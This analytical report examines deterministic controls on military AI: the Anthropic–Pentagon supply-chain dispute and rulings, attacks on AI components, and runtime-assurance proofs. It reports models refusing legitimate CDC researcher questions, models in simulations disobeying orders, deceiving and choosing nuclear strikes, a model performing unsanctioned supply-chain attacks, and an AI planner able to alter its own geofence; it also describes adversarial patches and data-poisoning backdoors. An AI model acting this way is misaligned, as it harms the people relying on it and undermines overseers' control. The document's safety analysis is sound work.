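| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Retraining makes the planner keep well away from houses |
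| Controllability | People can monitor it and take corrective action | The operator sees the planned route and can abort it |

Fixed rules help mainly with controllability. A geofence makes a bad planner easier to correct but no better at planning, and steerability by definition concerns the inside of the model, which a geofence doesn't change. The memorandum sets no thresholds. Robustness is the hardest property to define because the conditions outside the intended ones are unlimited, and a supplier will want its contract to list the ones that count.

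The more important passage for suppliers requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval.

A contract can forbid a supplier to switch off a model and financially penalize it for doing so, but the supplier would still have the "capability", as would anyone who broke into its computers. To remove that capability, the department has to run its own copy of the weights on machines the supplier can't reach. This is sensible for a weapon anyway, though the department must then detect faults and install replacements without the supplier having direct access. The memorandum leaves open whether a refusal that the supplier trained into the model before delivery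 counts as a capability to prevent its use.

Agency heads must also terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. They can terminate for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency can grant a waiver for up to a year, but its head must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

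The memorandum doesn't define a pattern or say how many incidents make one. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. Those policies forbid unauthorized or unlawful surveillance, so a company that knowingly built tools for it could in principle also lose its contracts. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses such passages, saying that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

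Much of the detail was left to later documents. Apart from the new edition of Directive 3000.09, those due by September 3 included a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a plan for computing resources. A joint strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices, was due by October 3, as were standard testing methods. None of these seems to be public as of early December 2026, though some may be classified or under White House review.

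*Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) describes a June policy that re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, one of the bodies that must write the missing governance policy. In October, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces these practices to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, so they are not the missing policy either.

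### How the dispute with Anthropic began

Anthropic's two restrictions predate the dispute over them. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The usage policy for defence work allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department knew of both prohibitions when it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic in July 2025.

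That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9, while they were still negotiating, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

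The dispute worsened in January, when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports in the court record identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a challenge to the operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

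On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If he refused, the department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hegseth also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which could compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk treats it as a danger, while using the Act treats it as indispensable.

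Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. His lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the ban on commercial activity. The formal designation came on March 3, under two laws. On the morning of March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their latest draft contract.

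OpenAI had meanwhile announced its own agreement to supply AI to the department. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreement's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the department's business, but his claim can be tested. A safety layer restrains the department only if the department can't switch it off, and a layer that the supplier controls is hard to reconcile with the rule NSPM-11 set in June.

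### What each side argued

The government's main concern was that a commander must be able to rely on the tools in a plan. If officers plan a rescue around a model that refuses to help halfway through, people may die. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates this uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its restrictions if the department called to request them in real time, which would be a poor arrangement in a war.

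Another argument for letting the government decide was that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out a chief executive. The department also said it did not want the forbidden uses. The radio station WFMD quotes department spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

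Anthropic's argument about weapons was largely an engineering one. Amodei wrote that the restrictions came from what the company knew about its models' abilities and failures, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He objected to surveillance because he thought AI could use data on Americans in ways lawmakers had not anticipated, so requiring only that a use be lawful was too weak a test. Anthropic accepted that the department makes the military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier.

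Parnell's statement makes the disagreement look smaller than it was. If the department had no interest in those uses, it would have given up little by writing the restrictions into a contract, at least for now. But Directive 3000.09 lets the department field weapons that choose their own targets once senior officials approve them, so Anthropic was ruling out something that US policy permits. It is also unclear what "lethal autonomous warfare" covers, such as whether it includes a patrol drone that picks out trucks by itself while an operator watches and can call off the attack. A commander has to ask the supplier about such cases if the supplier decides what the term means, but the restriction may cover very little if the department decides.

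I think Anthropic had the better argument about reliability, and the government had the better argument about who should make the final decision. These positions are compatible because a company can be right that its product is unfit for a job, and can publish the product's limits, without being the right body to hold a standing veto over its use.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on March 9 because the department had used two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The law at issue in her court covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She found that openly insisting on contract terms was not sabotage or subversion, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic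 for its public criticism.

Michael's memo of March 2 warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during operations, but the technical evidence contradicted this. Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has it, and cannot see the department's prompts. The government stopped relying on the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still feared that the company might quietly train its own views into a future version. Lin saw no articulable basis for expecting that, and she noted that the government was still discussing joint work on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

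The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on September 25 in a 2–1 decision. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The conservative news site RedState quotes the opinion at length in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks, and that good intentions make no difference. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as deceptive or subversive interference, which would exclude restrictions a company announces openly.

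Katsas took seriously both the danger that a model stops working during an operation and the danger that an unconstrained model invents targets. He left the president and the Secretary to balance them, so the ruling does not establish that Claude would fail in combat. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms.

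The refusals appear to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency, in 2025. The agency was using the commercial model, which has more safeguards than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. These refusals are weak evidence of how a different version would behave in a war, but they show that a trained refusal can block legitimate work and that a customer may discover this only when it happens. Tests before deployment will catch only some of these cases.

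The appeals court's reasoning logically extends well beyond Anthropic, because most large suppliers train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

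The government opposed the petition on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court seems not to have ruled on the petition by early December.

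For now, Lin's injunction blocks one designation but the other remains in force, so the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, contractors do not have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. This appears to conflict with RedState's account that Anthropic permits weapons development. He may have been referring to the stricter commercial terms, under which some defence contractors presumably buy Claude.

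### Four kinds of supplier limit

A supplier can limit the use of its model in four ways that work very differently, but in much of the dispute Anthropic's "restrictions" were treated as one thing.

| Limit | Is it deterministic? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | No. It is a fixed text, but people interpret it and no machine enforces it | Whoever agreed to it |
| Trained refusal | No. It is part of the AI component | Everyone who uses that copy of the weights |
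| Filter on prompts or answers | Yes if it is a fixed list, no if it is a trained model | Everyone whose requests pass through it |
| Hosting by the supplier | Yes, as far as cutting off access goes | Any customer without its own copy |

The companies whose platforms carried Claude Gov agreed to Anthropic's two restrictions as contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the department did. If an officer had used Claude Gov to choose targets for an autonomous weapon, the contract could not have stopped the first strike. If Anthropic had found out, it could at most have complained or sued afterwards.

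A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, so it works without a contract, even on a network the supplier can't reach, and applies to people who never read the terms. It is also the least predictable of the four, because its makers can't list the prompts that will trigger it. Claude might refuse to help plan a lawful strike and then agree when someone describes the same strike as a logistics exercise. A customer that holds the weights and has the legal right to change them can try to train the refusal away, but nobody can check that it is gone for every input.

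Filters sit outside the model, so engineers can inspect them separately. A rule that blocks every request from an unlisted account is deterministic, but one that blocks "requests about autonomous weapons" usually needs a second trained model to recognise them, which adds a second unpredictable component. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene during use. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

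A supplier has the most control over a model when it runs the model on its own servers. It can then close a customer's account, which stops the model from answering that customer whatever the prompt. This ends lawful uses along with forbidden ones, possibly in the middle of a battle, which is the outcome the government fears most. The supplier of Claude Gov could not cut off access this way, and NSPM-11 now directs agencies to make sure that no supplier can.

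Once the supplier no longer hosts the model, the only limits left are a contract that can't be enforced in time and the model's refusals, which nobody can fully predict. An interlock is a better limit for weapons. If the patrol drone used a language model as its planner, the two-message release interlock would restrain it regardless of how the model had been trained. The department would own the interlock, so no company could disable it remotely. But the department could remove it, and a supplier worried about that would still need a contract term or a law. Surveillance is harder to limit because software that searches millions of Americans' records has no release circuit to block, and neither does a targeting program.

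## Experiments on how the AI component fails

An interlock is worth fitting only if the AI component behind it fails in ways that matter, and much of the evidence that it does comes from experiments. Some researchers attack detectors like the one on the patrol drone. Others put language models in charge of imaginary countries and study how they act in a simulated crisis.

### Hiding a vehicle from a detector

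Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tried to hide cars from a detector trained on overhead images by using adversarial patches, which are printable patterns that a computer adjusts to lower the detector's confidence score for a vehicle. They pasted the patches into test images on the car's roof, on the ground around it, or along its two sides, and compared them with patches that had a random pattern.

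The table shows the detector's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The score falls when the detector misses cars or marks cars that don't exist. Without a patch, the detector scored 56.2.

| Position of the patch | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| Around the car | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| On two sides | 39.7 | 10.9 |

Woo and Lee attribute most of the drop to the optimised patterns. The detector's confidence scores support this, falling by 86 per cent on average with the optimised patch around the car and by 21 per cent with the random one. The accuracy figures support it less well, because a random patch on the roof lowers accuracy about 70 per cent as much as the optimised one. An enemy who knows nothing about neural networks could therefore get much of the benefit from any large, busy pattern. Simulated weather and lighting changes, such as fog, rain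 and darkness, also cut accuracy from 56.2 to 34.2 with no patch.

Printed patches on real cars gave more uneven results. In measurements that the paper credits to an earlier study, cameras filmed three cars from a building about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. On a side street, a roof patch reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level, while a patch around the car reduced it only to 43 per cent in one test and 75 per cent in another. In a car park, the roof patch's results ranged from 21 to 75 per cent. If the patrol drone's detector reports anything that scores above 0.5 and a truck normally scores 0.9, a reduction to 25 per cent of normal would lower the score to 0.23, and the detector would miss the truck. A reduction to 75 per cent would lower it only to 0.68, and the detector would still report the truck.

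These tests favoured the attacker, who knew everything about the detector and faced no defence. Keeping the weights secret would make the attack harder, but *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes camouflage that fools vehicle detectors even when the attacker has no access to their weights. However, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that patterns developed in a simulator may work poorly on real vehicles, because simulators contain few vehicle models and scenes. It adds that detectors generally resist the invisibly small pixel changes that fool simpler image classifiers. The attacker therefore usually needs a change large enough for a person to see.

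An operator watching the video might notice a garish patch on a truck's roof, so some researchers have tried to make patches less conspicuous. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes earlier work that restricts the patch to the main colours of the scene, so that both people and detectors overlook the vehicle.

A fixed rule cannot find a truck that the detector has missed. Whether it can limit the harm depends on what it does when the detector reports nothing. If the interlock closes the firing circuit only after the detector finds a truck, a missed truck is not attacked. A rule against firing when a person is within 50 metres sounds more protective, but if the detector is the only means of finding people, the rule allows the weapon to fire near anyone the detector misses.

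### Giving an object the wrong label

An enemy might also want to make the drone attack something that isn't a target, such as a bus. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker can choose the false label a classifier gives a physical object, and that the label can persist across many viewing angles. They 3D-printed a toy turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in two. The turtle was close to the camera, and the classifier only had to label the picture, so the result doesn't show that anyone could do the same to a bus seen from a drone.

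The geofence enforces only the edge of the strip, and few fixed rules help when the detector mislabels something inside it. A no-fire zone around a school or a bus station works whatever the detector reports, provided somebody drew it beforehand. A rule could also compare the label with a separate measurement, such as the object's length on radar, and refuse to fire at an "armed truck" twelve metres long. That would protect many buses, but not minibuses, which are too short to trigger the rule.

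### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning introduces errors into a detector through its training data. In a 2017 experiment called *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added altered pictures to the training data of a road-sign detector. It performed normally on ordinary signs but identified stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs more than 90 per cent of the time. The effect partly survived when the researchers retrained the network on Swedish signs, where the sticker reduced accuracy by about 25 per cent on average.

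Attackers may need less poisoned training data than people once assumed, according to October 2025 work on language models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in each, although the largest model had seen more than twenty times as much data as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish. More useful sabotage might take more documents, and the number may not carry over to detectors.

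The finding is still a concern for a drone whose makers retrain it every few weeks on footage from the front, because the enemy controls much of what that footage shows. If the enemy parks decoys with a particular marking where the drone will film them, and the people labelling the images mistake them for the real thing, the decoys become training data for the next version of the detector.

The hash check on the weights file doesn't detect the poisoning, because the approved file is the poisoned one. The detector may also pass ordinary acceptance tests, since it behaves properly until the trigger appears. The geofence and the time limit still work because they don't use the detector's output.

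### Defences, GARD and SABER

Researchers have proposed many defences against altered images, and for years most of them failed soon after publication. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven shared a weakness that let the researchers break six of them completely and one partly. The defences had worked against existing attacks but failed against attacks designed specifically to defeat them.

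DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019, partly to get better tests. Its researchers built Armory, a public test bed on which anyone can run attacks against defences under the same conditions.

A few defences come with a proof. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, covers part of the picture with a blank square, runs the classifier, then moves the square and repeats. If the square is large enough, at least one position hides the whole adversarial patch. When the labels disagree, the program adds a second square and uses the new results to choose a label. On a standard set of photographs, it labelled 84 per cent of clean pictures correctly. For 62 per cent of the pictures, the researchers proved that no square patch covering up to 2 per cent of the image would change the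 correct label.

Checkable guarantees are unusual for systems that contain a neural network. This one does not cover the other 38 per cent of pictures or larger patches. A sheet that covers much of a truck's roof takes up far more than 2 per cent of the image of the truck itself, which is what a targeting system has to label. The method also runs the classifier many times per picture, which may take more power than a small drone has.

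According to DARPA's *SABER*, the agency's summary of GARD's successor in this field, researchers have mostly tested such attacks in controlled conditions and have not demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risk to fielded systems remains "largely unknown". Woo and Lee's experiment with three cars and the turtle experiment both have this limitation. Dust, motion blur or a badly printed sheet could spoil an attack, and dust and motion blur could also make the detector worse when there is no attack.

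SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of preparation, nine months of exercises on uncrewed ground vehicles, another nine months with drones, and a final stage to write up the methods. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also target the sensors, the data links or the surroundings.

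The work is at an early stage. In February, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. Results on drones are therefore unlikely before 2027, and the US Defense Department may classify the most useful results.

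### Language models in simulated crises

A language model that drafts options for a commander can recommend too much force even when it has not misread any picture. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the role of a national leader. Interest in such tests grew after 2023, when the US military reportedly tried five language models in a simulated conflict, according to the Stanford research institute HAI (2024).

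*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. *Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger one. The newest are a war game between two nuclear powers, in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), and a set of multiple-choice questions, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

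| Study | What the models did | Size | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Ran eight invented countries for 14 turns, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack | 5 models, 10 runs each per starting point | A score that weights each action by its severity | All five escalated, and nuclear strikes were rare |
| Xu and colleagues | Acted as agents in four high-stakes scenarios | 12 models, 14,400 runs | Whether the model took a catastrophic action or deceived anyone | Models did both without instructions to do so |
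| Payne | Played rival leaders in seven kinds of crisis | 3 models, 21 games, 329 turns | Highest step reached on a ladder of 30 options | Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Chose one of a fixed list of responses in 151 scenarios | 8 models, 380,560 answers | Share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use | 8 to 23 per cent in the crisis scenarios, with actual use below 2 per cent |

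The last two rows are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games but chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single answers. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of games of 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's. The rest of the gap is presumably due to the conditions of the game, in which an opponent keeps escalating and a player can be about to lose.

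Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of other features of those scenarios. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times a rule that simulates accidents had replaced its chosen action with a more severe one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out nuclear war once, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 never did. None of the three models ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

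Xu and colleagues designed their scenarios so that the model could succeed only by crossing a line. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model will ever cross it, but it provides little evidence of how often a model would reach that line in ordinary work. Their more useful findings are that stronger reasoning often made the behaviour worse and that some models disobeyed a superior's orders. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that the disobedience included nuclear strikes.

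None of these experiments closely resembles the uses of language models that armed forces have described so far. During the African Lion exercise in Morocco in 2026, soldiers used Claude to query Project Maven's data in plain English, according to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). A person approved the target and ordered the artillery to fire. A model that retrieves reports for a targeting officer does not have the task of saving a country or choosing among escalating nuclear options, and a different prompt could change its behaviour. Jensen and colleagues accept this and call for separate tests of the tools people actually use. They also had no human answers to compare with the models'. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in an earlier US–China war game and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

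The objection is a good reason to ignore the exact percentages, but it applies less to a second result from Jensen and colleagues, who put every question to each model five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation was deliberate, because the researchers left the models' random word choice on and shuffled the options each time. With the randomness off, an officer would get the same recommendation every time he asked, and would not see that a different order of options would have produced another.

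Fixed rules deal well with the most alarming of these failures, because a model with no connection to any weapon can't launch one against orders, however it reasons. Bad advice is harder to guard against. A deterministic control could put each question to the model five times with the options in a different order, and warn the officer whenever the answers differ. On the questions of Jensen and colleagues, it would have raised a warning 57 per cent of the time, which is probably often enough for officers to start ignoring the warnings. It would also miss mistakes the model makes consistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers in the crisis scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

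The officer still makes the final check, and the tools are meant to save him time. In one drill in Morocco, a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier took three minutes.

### Breaking into the network around a control

The geofence's coordinates and the program that checks them usually reach the aircraft from a computer on the ground, as do software interlocks and their updates. Anyone who controls those computers can move the geofence, and the drone will then reliably follow the wrong boundary.

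In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated machine for administrators. Its builders left no deliberate way in. Each model started on a computer with access to the network but no login, and was told only to obtain the scrambled password of the research section's chief administrator.

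Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's test network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the network and had expected no model released in 2026 to get through it.

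Several conditions made the test easier for the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they started roughly where an intruder with an infected laptop would. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two results may differ simply because the targets were not equally well defended.

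Zero Energy was also an office network, and the patrol drone's flight computer is nothing like an office PC. The result applies more to the machines on the ground where people plan missions, store maps and build updates, which are much closer to what the models broke into. It is also fairly likely that no one is monitoring a laptop in a forward base, whether or not someone monitors the headquarters network.

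An enemy would probably have to get past OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring to use GPT-6.2 Astra this way through the company's service. Models with downloadable weights have no such supervision. In 2026 AISI found that recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, similar abilities could be available to anyone in the first half of 2027, although AISI cautioned that open models might not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly.

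Much of a fixed rule's value comes from the checks engineers ran on one particular version, and an intruder can replace that version or its settings. The hash check helps against a replaced file only if the intruder can't change the list of approved hashes. The strongest protection is physical. An interlock wired into the firing circuit has no password to steal, and an intruder can't use the network to change a boundary stored in memory that only a technician with a cable can rewrite. But a commander then can't redraw the strip by radio when the front moves, and some commanders will reasonably refuse to accept that limit.

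The intruder could also be the AI component. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that someone else will later install. A present-day detector can't do this, since it only draws boxes. But if a language model plans the drone's missions from a computer that can also write to the geofence, the geofence restrains the model only as long as the model doesn't alter it.

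## What can be proved about a deterministic control

Even if nobody tampers with the geofence, it still has to stop a moving aircraft, which may be flown by a trained planner whose behaviour nobody can predict. Engineers can prove, without examining the planner, that the aircraft will stay inside the fence. The proof depends on a few assumptions about the physical world, and an enemy can make some of them false.

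### The Simplex architecture

Much of runtime assurance goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade the control software of a running system. Simplex pairs a capable controller that nobody has verified with a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor decides which of them is in charge. On the patrol drone, the unverified controller is the trained planner, and the fallback controller only brakes to a halt. Many times a second, the drone's computers go through four steps:

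1. The planner proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the drone's position and speed.
3. The monitor calculates where the drone would stop if the planner's command ran until the next check and the fallback controller then took over.
4. If the drone would stop inside the fence, the command goes through. If it would not, the fallback controller takes over immediately.

The monitor has to look ahead because a drone can be inside the fence and already be certain to cross it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the machine can stay within the rules indefinitely. Its example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can't stop in time.

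Suppose the patrol drone can hover, as a quadcopter can. It flies straight at the fence at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Its braking distance is v²/2a, or 400/8, which is 50 m. If braking starts half a second after the monitor triggers it, the drone covers another 10 m, so the monitor must act when the drone is at least 60 m from the fence. A winged aircraft would have to turn away instead of stopping, so its distance would depend on its turning circle.

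The drone starts in a state from which the fallback controller can stop it inside the fence. At every check, either the planner's command leaves it in such a state, or the fallback controller takes over and stops it, so the drone never crosses the fence. This proof doesn't depend on how the planner works. It holds even if the planner is badly trained or under enemy control, and the planner's makers can retrain it without redoing the proof.

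Hobbs and colleagues still warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. If the planner kept steering the drone toward the fence, the drone would never cross it but would spend its patrol braking.

### Control barrier functions

The switching monitor leaves the drone alone until 60 m and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it, and a filter enforces one condition on it:

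dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks towards zero as h does, so h never becomes negative. With γ = 0.5 per second, h can lose at most about 39 per cent of its value in any one second.

For the drone, let d be the distance to the fence and v the speed toward it, and ignore the delay. A suitable function is

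h = d − v²/2a

This is the distance that would be left over if the drone braked fully now. If u is the drone's acceleration toward the fence, then d shrinks at the rate v and v grows at the rate u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Substituting this into the condition and solving for u gives the highest acceleration that the filter permits:

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

The table applies this formula at each distance to a drone moving at 20 m/s, with a = 4 m/s² and γ = 0.5 per second.

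| Distance to the fence | h | Highest permitted acceleration toward the fence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 50 m | +1 m/s² |
| 90 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 10 m | −3 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 | −4 m/s² |

If the planner commands +2 m/s² at 100 m, the filter reduces this to +1 m/s². If the planner commands the drone to slow down there, the filter leaves the command unchanged. In two dimensions, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the planner's, so it doesn't correct a drone flying parallel to the fence. A larger γ makes the filter act later and more sharply. At γ = 2 it would let the drone hold 20 m/s until 60 m, whereas at 0.5 it starts slowing the drone at 90 m.

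The formula never requires more braking than the drone can produce, because at h = 0 it requires exactly 4 m/s². Many plausible functions fail this test. With the simpler choice h = d, a drone at d = 40 m moving at 20 m/s would have to slow at 10 m/s² to satisfy the condition, which it can't do.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls finding safe sets perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in the field, because once control inputs have limits, the general methods need too much computation for a machine with many variables. In the method used on an F-16, the computer simulates the fallback manoeuvre for a fixed time from the aircraft's present state, rather than using a formula for the safe set. The present state counts as safe if the whole simulated path obeys the limits and ends in a small region that engineers already know to be safe, such as level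 flight. As the aircraft nears the edge of the safe set, the filter blends more of the fallback manoeuvre into the pilot's or planner's command.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Hobbs and colleagues note that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real machine differs significantly from the model. The table shows what happens to the drone if the monitor acts at 60 m and one of its assumptions is false.

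| Assumption | How it could be false | Where the drone stops |
|---|---|---|
| The model of the drone's motion is correct | A heavier load cuts braking to 3 m/s² | 17 m past the fence |
| The delay is known | Braking starts after 1 second instead of 0.5 | 10 m past the fence |
| The measurements are true | False position data adds 80 m to the apparent distance | 80 m past the fence |
| The fallback controller works | The motors don't respond to the braking command | It doesn't stop |
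| The fence is in the right place | Someone enters a boundary 200 m too far out | Up to 200 m past the intended line |

The 60 m figure also assumes that the drone holds its speed during the half-second delay. If the planner accelerates at 4 m/s² until the brakes take effect, the drone reaches 22 m/s and needs 71 m in total to stop. A monitor designed for a hostile planner has to use the larger number.

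The monitor's checking rate also matters. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) points out that a monitor that samples too slowly can miss a rise in risk and call the trusted controller too late. If the drone's monitor checked once a second, it could detect the drone 61 m from the fence, take no action, and next detect it at 41 m. The drone would then stop 19 m past the fence.

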